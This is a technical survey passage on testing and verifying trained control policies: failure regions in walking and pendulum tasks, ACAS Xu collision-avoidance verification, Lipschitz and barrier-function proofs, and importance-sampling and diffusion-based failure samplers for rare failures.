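The clearest evidence for thin coverage comes from *Learning to Locomote* by Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), who trained simulated walking machines with TD3 and varied the range of joint angles from which runs began. One set of policies trained on a narrow range near the default posture, and another on the wider range used in the test. They trained each policy ten times and averaged the total reward.

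| Machine | Share of full joint range in the test | Trained on the test range | Trained on the narrow range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 30% | 2,359 | 644 |
| Two-legged walker | 50% | 1,793 | 199 |
| Two-legged walker | 100% | 585 | 10 |
| One-legged hopper | 30% | 1,358 | 761 |
| Four-legged ant | 100% | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| Half-cheetah | 100% | 2,002 | 2,118 |

Coverage explains only part of the loss. On the narrow range the walker earned 2,459, so training on the full range recovered 575 points and left it 1,874 short. Some of the remaining starts may be physically impossible to recover from, but the shortfall doesn't measure a physical limit, because Reda and colleagues also found that a wider range slows learning and makes the final policy worse. The half-cheetah is the exception to the coverage pattern, they suggest, because it settles stably on the ground from almost any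 start, which brings it back to familiar situations. Since they report average rewards, their results can't show whether the failures lie just outside the training range.

A policy can also succeed from positions far outside its training starts. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes a policy for balancing a pole on a cart in a laboratory. Its training runs began with the pole within 0.08 radians (4.6 degrees) of upright. In all five experiments, it recovered after someone tapped the pole up to about 14 degrees from upright, three times the training limit. The taps were gentle, so we can't tell from them where the basin ends.

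The policy had probably seen such angles, because an untrained policy lets the pole fall from any start, so training includes steeper angles too. Coverage depends on the situations visited during training, which can span a much wider range than the starts. However, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lyapunov Density Models* that a controller can take a familiar action in a familiar state and still end up where every available action is unfamiliar. A start in the middle of the training range may therefore fail because the run reaches such a state a hundred steps later. On a failure map, a region of these starts would look unrelated to the training starts even though thin coverage caused the failures.

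The simulator used for training also matters. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies two cart-pole policies, one trained on a simplified linear model and the other on a model of the laboratory equipment. It tests both on the laboratory model from 80,979 starts, with 40 seconds per run, and the policy trained on that model has a much larger basin. The paper adds starts around those that had already succeeded, so the share of starts that pass is not the share of the whole space that would pass. The comparison between the policies still holds, since both faced the same starts and physics.

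#### Errors peculiar to one network

*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) gives a good example of such an error, in a pendulum policy that earned more reward when it swung up clockwise than counterclockwise. The physics is symmetric and the training starts were uniform, so neither can explain the difference. The policy could still have practised more on one side by chance, which would make this another problem of coverage. A second policy sometimes let the upright rod tip over in one direction and then brought it round in a full circle. Both cases are differences in reward, which do not necessarily lead to failures.

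*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) shows how much the learning method can affect where policies fail. Its policies move a marker across a 12 by 12 board to a goal. With temporal difference learning, which updates its estimates after every move, the cells that lead to a successful goal form one large connected basin, but several regions never reach a neighbouring goal. Monte Carlo learning, which updates only at the end of a run, breaks the basins up further. Arguments from continuity don't apply here, because positions on the board can't differ by less than one cell.

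The studies above vary one thing at a time or report only averages, so they show that both coverage and chance in training matter but don't measure how much of a failure region each explains. A simple experiment that is still missing would train a pendulum policy with, say, five seeds on each of two ranges of starts, then map all ten policies on the same grid. A 41 by 41 grid would take 16,810 runs. Starts that fail under all ten policies point to a physical limit, and those that fail under all five policies from only one range point to coverage.

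### When a finer grid hardly helps

Even a connected failure region can have an edge so irregular that a grid can't pin it down. Celso Grebogi, Steven McDonald, Edward Ott and James Yorke gave a way to measure this in a 1983 paper, *Final state sensitivity*. Call a start uncertain at distance ε if another start within ε has the opposite outcome. The fraction of uncertain starts then scales as

$$f(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{a}$$

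where a is the uncertainty exponent. If the edge is a smooth curve, the uncertain starts form a band along it whose width is proportional to ε, so a = 1. A fractal edge shows new folds at every magnification. More of the square then lies close to it, and a is smaller. In a plane, a equals 2 minus the dimension of the edge, so an edge of dimension 1.8 has a = 0.2.

With a = 1, halving the grid spacing halves the uncertain fraction and takes four times as many runs. With a = 0.2, the same improvement needs a spacing $2^{1/0.2} = 32$ times finer, which takes 1,024 times as many runs. A 41 by 41 map would grow from 1,681 runs to 1.7 million. Likewise, an operator who measures the starting condition 32 times more accurately only halves the chance of being unable to predict the outcome.

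A pendulum under a smooth policy that acts continuously can't become chaotic, because its state has only two dimensions, angle and angular velocity, and paths in a two-dimensional state space can't cross. The edges of its failure regions are usually smooth curves. This argument doesn't apply to walking machines, because their states have many more dimensions and their velocities change abruptly when their feet hit the ground.

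### Chaos under trained policies

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which small differences between runs grow, for seven simulated tasks. They trained each policy with three seeds and tracked these differences over 1,000 steps from 20 starts. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, so neighbouring runs converged. All the trained policies had positive exponents on the walking and running tasks. With no policy acting, the exponents were zero, so the policies introduced the chaos.

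In one example, they changed the angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees, and the original and changed runs had clearly separated after 50 steps. They then varied the size of the change along one direction and plotted the total reward, which jumped up and down even though the policy did well on average. They describe this as a fractal return surface.

Such a surface does not by itself establish a fractal failure boundary. A walker can place its feet unpredictably and never fall, in which case every start passes and there is no boundary. In a later study, *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) report a stronger link to failure, with unstable motion often making a simulated humanoid trained with SAC fall over. After they trained the policy further, rewarding it for staying close to its own best run, the exponent for walking fell from 0.19 to 0.003 and the average reward rose slightly, from 920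 to 940.

If these exponents are rates per step, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 48 steps under the original policy and 2,700 steps under the retrained one, which is longer than the 1,000-step run. But a policy can have a low exponent and still perform very poorly. On the same task, PPO had an exponent of 0.012, so its runs were fairly predictable, but it earned a reward of only 28.

Fractals also appear in research on training, where they describe how reward varies with the network's weights rather than how a fixed policy's outcome varies with its starting condition. According to Young and Pugeault's 2024 summary, *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that the average reward can be a fractal function of the weights when λ exceeds −ln γ, where γ is the factor by which training discounts rewards at each later step. For γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.01 per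 step. A jagged reward landscape makes training harder, but the resulting policy may have failure regions with smooth edges.

Neither study by Young and Pugeault estimates the uncertainty exponent for pass-or-fail results, so the evidence for fractal failure boundaries under trained policies is indirect. For the lander, Mazouni and Gotlieb's four million results would be enough to estimate the exponent without new runs. One would count how often starts one, two, four and eight units apart have opposite outcomes. Each time the distance doubles, the count should double if the edges are smooth, but rise by only 15 per cent if the exponent is 0.2.

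## Aircraft collision avoidance and the gaps between grid points

The proofs that researchers have attempted for the starts between grid points mostly concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its networks are small and an encounter takes only a few numbers to describe, so a complete analysis is at least conceivable. (Mazouni and Gotlieb also used ACAS Xu, to compare fuzzers.)

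### From a table to 45 networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu receives seven facts about the aircraft that carries it, the ownship, and the other aircraft, the intruder. The prototype's networks cover these ranges:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance between the aircraft | 0 to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) |
| Bearing of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −180° to 180° |
| Heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's | −180° to 180° |
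| Ownship's speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until vertical separation is lost, τ | 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | one of five |

The system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

Its developers first computed the policy as a table. They divided encounters into discrete situations and used dynamic programming to score each advisory in each one. The raw table takes hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Even after a roughly 180-fold reduction, the table for horizontal turns exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

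*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) replaced the table with neural networks that need a thousandth of the storage. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. The networks learned by copying the table's scores, not by trial and error.

A copying error matters most when it changes which advisory has the best score, so the training penalises such errors more heavily. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) gives the weights used for a simplified open-source version called HorizontalCAS. An error of one unit counts as 1 if it can't change the choice, 80 if it makes a worse advisory look better, and 320 if it makes the best advisory look worse. The trained networks still gave a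 different advisory from the one in the table in 2.1 per cent of situations.

### One advisory or a whole encounter

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that can prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a region, including those between grid points. It tried the solver on the prototype's networks. One such statement is that the network outputs a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

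Such a proof covers only one advisory, and an encounter lasting a minute involves about 60. The networks could advise a sensible left turn and reverse it a second later. Proving that the aircraft stay apart requires closed-loop verification, which tracks both the advisories and the aircraft's movements through the whole encounter.

Breaking one of these statements also does not necessarily cause a collision. Another statement says that the networks must not rank "clear of conflict" last when the intruder is far away and much slower. The immediate result of breaking this rule is an unnecessary turn. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks break it, one of them on at least 2.35 per cent of the inputs the rule covers.

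Checks of single outputs remain a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 of them for ACAS Xu, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Some of the original checks ran for days or never finished.

### Working back from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters with the prototype's 45 networks. In their model, both aircraft fly at constant speed. The intruder flies straight, while the ownship has perfect sensors and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. It fails if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, which the industry calls a near mid-air collision. Bak and Tran checked for this once a second.

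These assumptions make collisions easier to avoid. A collision under them is therefore strong evidence against the networks, but a proof of safety would not cover pilot delay, sensor noise or manoeuvring intruders.

The analysis depends on state quantization. Bak and Tran divide positions, speeds and headings into cells and assign every state in a cell the advisory that the network gives at one representative point. Only the controller's input is rounded, and the aircraft still move continuously. A finite number of network runs is therefore enough to determine the controller's advisory in every state, whatever the network's size or type.

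They search backwards from collisions, because the collision states fill a small circle while the possible starts fill an enormous space. This is called backward reachability:

1. Divide all collision states into cells. With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, this takes 4 cells for position, 11 for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's and 240 for heading. There are also five possible last advisories, and the aircraft may be either level with each other or closing vertically. Multiplied together, these make 1,267,200 cases.
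2. For one case, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Find the cells that this earlier set overlaps. For each cell and each of the five advisories that could have come before, run the matching network. Keep the cell only if the network gives the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, the search has found a route from a permitted start to a collision. Otherwise, repeat steps 2 and 3 from the remaining cells. If none remain, no route leads to that collision case.
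5. When the search finds a route, pick a point in the middle of its starting set and run the original networks from there without rounding. If the aircraft collide, the failure is real. If they don't, halve one of the three cell sizes and search again.

Step 5 is needed because a collision may exist only in the rounded system. But if every start in a small ball receives the same advisories and ends in collision, enough halving is certain to find a real failure. Bak and Tran's proof uses the fact that such a ball leads to a set of collision states with nonzero volume, which must contain a whole cell once the cells are small enough.

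### Four collisions

With the coarse cells, the search usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks reproduced it. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail:

| Encounter | Ownship's speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn ordered as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 | 1,113 | 58 s |
| Intruder comes from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 61 s |
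| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 75 s |
| Slower intruder | 111 | 390 | 159 s |

In the first encounter, the ownship turned right as soon as the intruder came into range, and the two still ended up 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or an extra advisory not to turn might fix this. The starting values point to a simpler problem, which is that the ownship kept turning right for 56 seconds. If both aircraft had flown straight, they would have passed about 490 feet apart. One second of weak right turn followed by straight flight would have increased this to about 575 feet, enough to avoid the failure. The failure was therefore avoidable in Steinmetz and colleagues' sense, even without reacting earlier.

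In the second encounter, the system caused the collision. The aircraft would have passed about 4,260 feet apart without it, but the networks turned the ownship back into the intruder's path. Developers often judge collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions.

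The fourth encounter is perhaps the most worrying in practice, because the intruder doesn't have to be flying at nearly the speed of sound. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship. At that point the intruder's bearing jumps from −180° to 180°, although the aircraft have hardly moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the changed advisory. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump makes their own networks less accurate, and suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle, which don't jump.

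Bak and Tran also looked for conditions in which the system would be safe. They restricted the ownship to speeds of at least 1,000 feet per second and halved the cell sizes to 250 feet for position and 50 feet per second for speed. The search covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors and found no route to a collision. This proves the rounded controller safe in their model, but the original networks could still fail between the representative points. At ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, even the rounded controller failed, and refining the cells led to the third encounter in the table.

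These findings apply to the network compression of an early prototype under the stated assumptions. They don't show that the version of ACAS Xu that the industry later standardised, or any system in service, is unsafe. Bak and Tran don't report running the prototype's original table from the same starts, so we can't tell whether the compression introduced the errors or the table already contained them.

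### What random simulation found

For comparison, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft were level with each other, and another 100 batches in which they were closing vertically. The level encounters produced an average of about 17 collisions per batch, or one in 88,000 encounters. The vertically closing encounters averaged 0.07 collisions per batch, or one in 21 million.

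The intruder's bearing was uniformly random, so only about 0.26 per cent of the encounters, or 3,900 per batch, would have brought the aircraft within 500 feet if both had flown straight. Seventeen collisions therefore mean that the networks resolved over 99 per cent of these dangerous encounters.

In all the collisions that simulation found, the ownship was slow, averaging 133 feet per second, and the intruder was fast, averaging 998. No collision in 150 million level encounters involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, yet the backward search found one at 390. By the rule of three, collisions with intruders slower than 928 probably occur in fewer than one in 50 million uniformly sampled starts, so random testing would rarely find them. They may be more common in actual traffic, where speeds aren't uniformly distributed.

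### Covering the gaps with whole cells

Julian and Kochenderfer had already found a way to cover the points inside each cell. They used a verification tool, ReluVal, to find every advisory the network could give anywhere in the cell, instead of running the network at one point. They then assumed that any point in the cell could produce any of these advisories, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. They started with all encounters at the edge of the system's range and worked forwards until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If the set never included a collision, the actual networks were safe under the assumed movements.

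This took 227 processor-hours for HorizontalCAS, with 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries to ReluVal. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart if both fly at the assumed turn rates, with speeds fixed at 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. The proof failed when they allowed the turn rates to vary slightly, but networks retrained to give more alerts tolerated variations of 0.2 degrees per second.

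The networks may be safe even when the proof fails, because the method adds movements that may not be possible, and these can lead to collisions that wouldn't happen in a real encounter. For example, Julian and Kochenderfer couldn't prove safety when the two aircraft had equal speeds, and they attributed this to the added movements.

Bak and Tran ran their own method on the larger prototype networks at the same two speeds and found no collisions. The analysis took 61 seconds, compared with 227 hours, but it proves less because it covers only the rounded controller, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer's result covers every input the networks could receive.

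Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, removed both the rounding and the time limit for a related system that orders climbs and descents. They checked whether the networks gave only advisories permitted by a strategy that others had already proven safe. They proved two of the eight networks safe when the intruder is in level flight, leaving aside the "clear of conflict" advisory. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one example, a network ordered a climb and then a descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

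Each counterexample region counted here is a piece of the input space on which the network's formula is linear. Many neighbouring pieces may join into one larger region, so these counts aren't numbers of separate failure regions as this report uses the term.

Christensen and colleagues (2026) build the rounding into the controller instead. They compared HorizontalCAS networks with the table at all 2.15 million grid points and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong, which was at 0.35 per cent of points on average. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory if there is one. It therefore agrees with the table at every grid point.

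The rounding can be large, though. With 41 evenly spaced bearings, neighbouring values are 9 degrees apart, so the system may place an intruder 10,000 feet away up to 785 feet to the side of its true position. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for inputs between the grid points to future work. Agreement with the table also doesn't prove that the table's advisories prevent collisions. But since this controller rounds its inputs, a backward search like Bak and Tran's could in principle prove whole encounters safe for the system as flown. That search would be much larger for the standardised ACAS Xu, which they estimate would need about 1.2 billion grid points per network, compared with 53,792 here.

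### When a grid of passing tests is a proof

A tester can also prove safety between grid points by measuring how far each run was from failing. Let m(x) be the safety margin of the run from start x, such as the smallest distance between the aircraft minus 500 feet. The run passes if m(x) is positive. Suppose the tester knows a number L, the Lipschitz constant, that limits how fast the margin can change:

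$$|m(x)-m(y)| \le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for any two starts x and y. On a grid with spacing h in d dimensions, no start is further than $h\sqrt d/2$ from the nearest grid point, which in two dimensions is the critical radius for finding a disc. If $x_i$ is the grid point nearest to x, then

$$m(x) \ge m(x_i) - \frac{L h\sqrt d}{2}.$$

So if the margin at every grid point is larger than $Lh\sqrt d/2$, no start between the points can fail. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) uses the same argument with a separate L around each point, so that one steep area doesn't raise the required margin everywhere.

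For a two-dimensional example, vary only the intruder's starting position, over a square with sides of 10,000 feet, and let both aircraft fly straight. Moving the start by one foot changes the closest distance by at most one foot, so L = 1. With a spacing of 100 feet, the required margin is

$$\frac{1\times100\times\sqrt2}{2} \approx 71 \text{ feet}.$$

If all 10,000 grid runs keep the aircraft more than 571 feet apart, every start in the square is safe.

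If the ownship reacts to the intruder and L rises to 20, the required margin becomes 1,414 feet. To keep it at 71 feet, the tester would have to reduce the spacing to 5 feet and run 4 million encounters, the same number of runs as for the lander map. The condition also can't hold near the edge of a failure region, because the margin falls to zero there, so an irregular edge leaves more of the space unproven.

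#### Why L is hard to find

ACAS Xu may have no valid L, because its advisories change abruptly. Two nearly identical starts can fall on opposite sides of the border between a weak left and a strong right turn. After one second, the ownship's headings in the two runs differ by 4.5 degrees. If it then flies straight for 20 seconds at 800 feet per second in both runs, its final positions are about 1,260 feet apart, however close the starts were. Later advisories may reduce this difference, but they are not guaranteed to.

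If a policy acts smoothly, L exists, but as with the pendulum, it can grow with every step. If each step can multiply small differences by 1.1, a proof has to allow for a factor of about 300 after 60 steps. With grid points 100 feet apart, the required margin would then rise from 71 feet to more than 21,000 feet.

Copying a well-behaved controller accurately doesn't guarantee a small L either. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) warns that the copying network's error can have steep slopes, especially if the network has more parameters than it needs.

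A tester can estimate L from test runs by taking many pairs of nearby starts, dividing the difference in margin by the distance between the starts, and using the largest ratio. This estimate may be too low, because the margin may change more steeply somewhere between the sampled pairs. A proof needs an upper bound on L, but *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes this kind of estimate, for a single step of the system, as a lower bound.

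Bounding L for the network alone is easier, but the result may be too large to be useful. *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (2024) found a value of 3.15 for a trained controller, while its stability proof allowed at most 1.26. To meet that limit, it multiplied the network's final weights by 0.4. The paper describes the controller's behaviour as unchanged, but if the final layer has no constant term, the scaling reduces every command to 40 per cent of its original strength.

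#### Proving one step at a time

A barrier function avoids the growth of L over a long run. It assigns a number to every state, negative wherever the aircraft have collided. If every state with a non-negative number leads to another such state one step later, a run that starts with a non-negative number can never reach a collision. The tester only has to prove that this condition holds for a single step, so L doesn't compound over 60 steps. The advisories still jump at borders, but the tester can check every advisory possible near a border, as Julian and Kochenderfer do for their cells.

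Someone first has to find a suitable barrier function, and the number of grid points still grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe a state. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) gives an upper limit of $(2D/\varepsilon)^d$ on the points needed to put every state within a distance ε of one of them, where D is the diameter of the set of states and d is the number of quantities. If D is ten times ε, the limit is 400 points for two quantities, 3.2 million for the five distances, angles and speeds of an aircraft encounter, and about $1.4 \times 10^{61}$ for the 47 numbers that describe a Humanoid start.

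## Humanoids and disturbance sequences, too large for a grid

A grid with 40 values per axis takes 1,600 runs for two quantities, 2.56 million for four and about $10^{24}$ for fifteen. A coarser grid hardly helps, because a Humanoid start is described by 47 numbers, and even two values for each make $2^{47}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$, combinations. At 24 milliseconds per run, the time Lin and colleagues needed for one lander test, testing them all would take more than 100,000 years.

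With this many dimensions, a failure region can also be wide in every direction and still be hard to hit by random sampling. A box-shaped region that spans 86.3 per cent of the range of each of the 47 quantities fills only 0.1 per cent of the input space, because $0.863^{47} \approx 0.001$.

Random testing can still measure the failure rate, because the bounds for a clean test set are the same for 47 quantities as for two. But it takes a very large number of runs when failures are very rare, and it doesn't produce a usable map. The methods that replace the grid try to predict where the failures are and do most of their runs there.

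### Learning from earlier versions of a policy

Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested trained policies on two simulated tasks. In one, the policy drives a car, and each starting condition is a track shape described by 12 numbers. In the other, the policy keeps a humanoid on its feet, and each starting condition is a standing pose. Random testing typically needed about 1,000 runs to find a first failure in driving and 110,000 with the humanoid.

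A tester could train a second network to predict from the starting conditions alone whether a run will fail, and then run the starts it rates most likely to fail. Training that network requires examples of failure, and the finished humanoid policy fails so rarely that collecting 100 failures by random sampling would take about ten million runs.

Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor using failures from earlier, weaker versions of the policy. If an early version falls in 1 per cent of its runs, 10,000 runs contain about 100 falls, and the developer already has those runs from training. The predictor only has to rank the dangerous starting conditions near the top, even if it gets the final policy's failure rate wrong.

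| Tests needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with the predictor (median) | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate of the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate of the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor found a first failure with about 200 times fewer tests in driving and 3,300 times fewer on the humanoid. Chen and Merkel's limit, a saving of at most half the tests, applies only to searches with no information about where the failures are, so the early versions must have supplied a great deal of it. Even so, a median of 33 tests to the first failure means that only 2 or 3 per cent of the chosen poses led to a fall.

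These counts leave out the runs used to train the predictor. Leaving them out is fairer than leaving out the 2,000 starts the fuzzers received in Lin and colleagues' comparison, because training the policy produces these runs anyway, if the logs are kept.

The method can miss failures in the final policy that earlier versions did not have. If the policy develops a flaw late in training, the humanoid may fall from poses it used to handle well, but the predictor will rate those poses as safe.

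### Correcting for the choice of starts

The predictor helped much less with estimating the failure rate, where the gain was about 15-fold in driving and 34-fold on the humanoid. A search can stop at the first failure, but estimating the rate also requires knowing how common each kind of failing start is.

Let $q(x)$ be the density from which the tester actually draws starts, while $p(x)$ is still their density in ordinary use. The failure rate doesn't change if its integral is multiplied and divided by q:

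$$\theta = \int F(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

This is importance sampling, which weights each failure by $p/q$, the same weighting used when the starts in use differ from those under test. The estimate averages to θ over many campaigns, provided q is above zero wherever a failing start can occur.

Suppose a predictor marks out a region A that holds 1 per cent of all starts. A tenth of the starts in A fail and all others pass, so θ is 0.001. A thousand random tests would find one failure on average, and none at all 37 per cent of the time. If the tester instead draws 500 starts from A and 500 from outside, about 50 runs fail. Starts in A are now 50 times as common as in use, so each failure has a weight of 0.02, and the estimate is

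$$\frac{50 \times 0.02}{1000} = 0.001.$$

Its standard error is about 0.00014. Random testing would need some 53,000 runs for the same precision.

If the predictor missed a region B that holds 0.1 per cent of all starts, and every start in B fails, θ doubles to 0.002. On average, only about 0.5 of the 1,000 tests land in B. In 60 per cent of campaigns none does, and the tester again reports 0.001, half the true rate, with a standard error of 0.00014 that makes the estimate look precise. In the other 40 per cent, at least one failure from B is counted with a weight of 1.98, which raises the estimate to about 0.003 or higher. The average over all campaigns is correct, but a tester runs only one. If the tester had drawn all 1,000 starts from A, the estimate would be 0.001 every time, and more tests would not correct it.

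The formula also shows how strongly to favour dangerous starts. If every run from x has the same outcome, the best choice is to draw only failing starts, in proportion to p, but this requires already knowing which starts fail. If a run from x fails with probability f(x), drawing starts in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$ gives the most precise estimate. A start that fails four times as often as another equally likely start should therefore get only twice as many tests.

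*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* applies the same weights to tests from an adversary, a second policy that learns to make the system fail. Lipkis and Agogino argue that common ways of speeding up such tests introduce expert bias and so endanger independent testing. Their objection is relevant to Prior Random Testing, which starts from the tester's judgement about which regions are difficult. A learned adversary avoids that bias, but like an expert, it can overlook a region.

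### Four hundred numbers for one landing

In the lander's initial-force map, the start varied while the seed kept the disturbances fixed. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) varies the disturbances instead, so each test is a sequence of random numbers, with one or more for every step of the run.

The pendulum receives a random torque at each of 100 steps and fails if it leans more than 30 degrees from upright. The lander receives wrong readings of its horizontal position and angle at each of 200 steps, 400 numbers in total, and fails if it touches down outside the pad. Both controllers are hand-written rules, so the experiments test the search method but provide little evidence about trained policies.

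To learn what the lander's failures look like, Delecki and colleagues ran it two billion times with random noise, which took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. About 1,100 landings failed, a rate of $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$. The pendulum failed in 0.021 per cent of 20 million runs. Each task has two failure modes. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, and the lander can drift off to either side when its readings of position and angle are consistently wrong in one direction.

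#### How the sampler learns

The sampler is a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into new sequences of disturbances. In training, the computer adds noise to example sequences step by step until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse each step. Delecki and colleagues also give the model a target margin by which the run should pass or fail. For the lander, this margin is the distance from the touchdown point to the edge of the pad.

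1. Draw 10,000 sequences from the ordinary noise, run the lander with each, and record the margins.
2. Train the model on these sequences and their margins. Set a threshold that half of the runs fall below.
3. Ask the model for 10,000 new sequences with margins between the threshold and failure. Run them and record the margins they really produce.
4. Lower the threshold so that half of the new runs fall below it. Retrain the model on every sequence so far that meets the previous threshold, and return to step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

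With the lander's budget of 100,000 runs, random testing would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of finding a failure. If each round only halved the share of ordinary noise under consideration, the sampler would need about 21 rounds to reach a failure rate of one in 1.8 million, but the budget allows ten. It needs fewer because its target can be a smaller margin than most of those sampled so far. Removing this target on a two-dimensional test problem doubled the number of rounds from four to eight.

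#### Why the likeliest failure is a poor guide

Delecki and colleagues compared the sampler with adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method. Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement learning adversary to choose the disturbance at each step and look for the most likely failure. The cross-entropy method moves two normal distributions towards the failures. For each method, they generated 1,000 runs and compared them with 1,000 real failures from random testing. Coverage is the share of real failures that have a generated run at least as close as their fifth-nearest real failure. A perfect sampler would score about 0.97.

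| Lander, after training | Generated runs that fail | Coverage of real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion sampler | 67% | 0.876 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.031 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | none |

Adaptive stress testing produced failures more reliably than the diffusion sampler, but its failures resembled only about 3 per cent of the real ones. If it had missed only one of two equally common failure modes, that share would have been nearly half, so it must also have missed most of the mode it found.

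A simplified lander shows how this can happen. Suppose the craft misses the pad whenever the sum of the 400 noise values, each measured in standard deviations, is too far from zero. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400} = 20$, and the measured failure rate corresponds to a limit of five standard deviations, so a run fails if the sum exceeds 100 or falls below −100. The most likely failing sequence with a positive sum has all 400 values at 0.25. Real noise is never this uniform, and in a typical failure on that side the values scatter as widely as usual around an average that is 0.25 too high.

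The most likely failure on the left, with every value at −0.25, is as likely as the one on the right. A search for a single best answer earns no extra reward for learning both. Moving from one to the other would require passing through sequences that land safely, which the reward penalises.

The missing mode also makes the estimated failure rate too low. If a tester adds 0.25 to every noise value on this simplified lander, about half of the runs fail on the right, and importance sampling weights them correctly. But a failure on the left now requires a sum ten standard deviations below the new average, which would happen about once in $10^{23}$ runs. The estimate would look very stable at $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$, which is half the true rate.

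The sampler's 67 per cent is the share of its own runs that fail, not the lander's failure rate. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses "failure rate" both for the share of a sampler's runs that crash, which should be high, and for a planner's probability of crashing, which should be low. Converting the first into the second requires the density q of every generated sequence. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that classical importance sampling needs an explicit likelihood model or an ideal reference distribution, and that realistic tests of autonomous systems rarely have either.

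### A commercial truck planner

Much of this work uses simple driver models. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), for example, a standard formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controls the speed of both cars at a simulated crossing. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares this formula with the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and random noise distorts the truck's reading of that vehicle's position. The truck crashed in 40.1 per cent of random runs when the formula controlled it, and in none of 2,000 when the commercial planner did.

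They then tried adaptive stress testing and the diffusion sampler on the commercial planner. After 1,000 training runs each, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs and the diffusion sampler in about 3 per cent, or nine runs. The sampler had far less training than on the lander. But the noise in its failures was much more plausible, with an average log probability density of about −1,490, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. These figures are sums over the time steps before a collision, so differences in run length may account for part of the gap.

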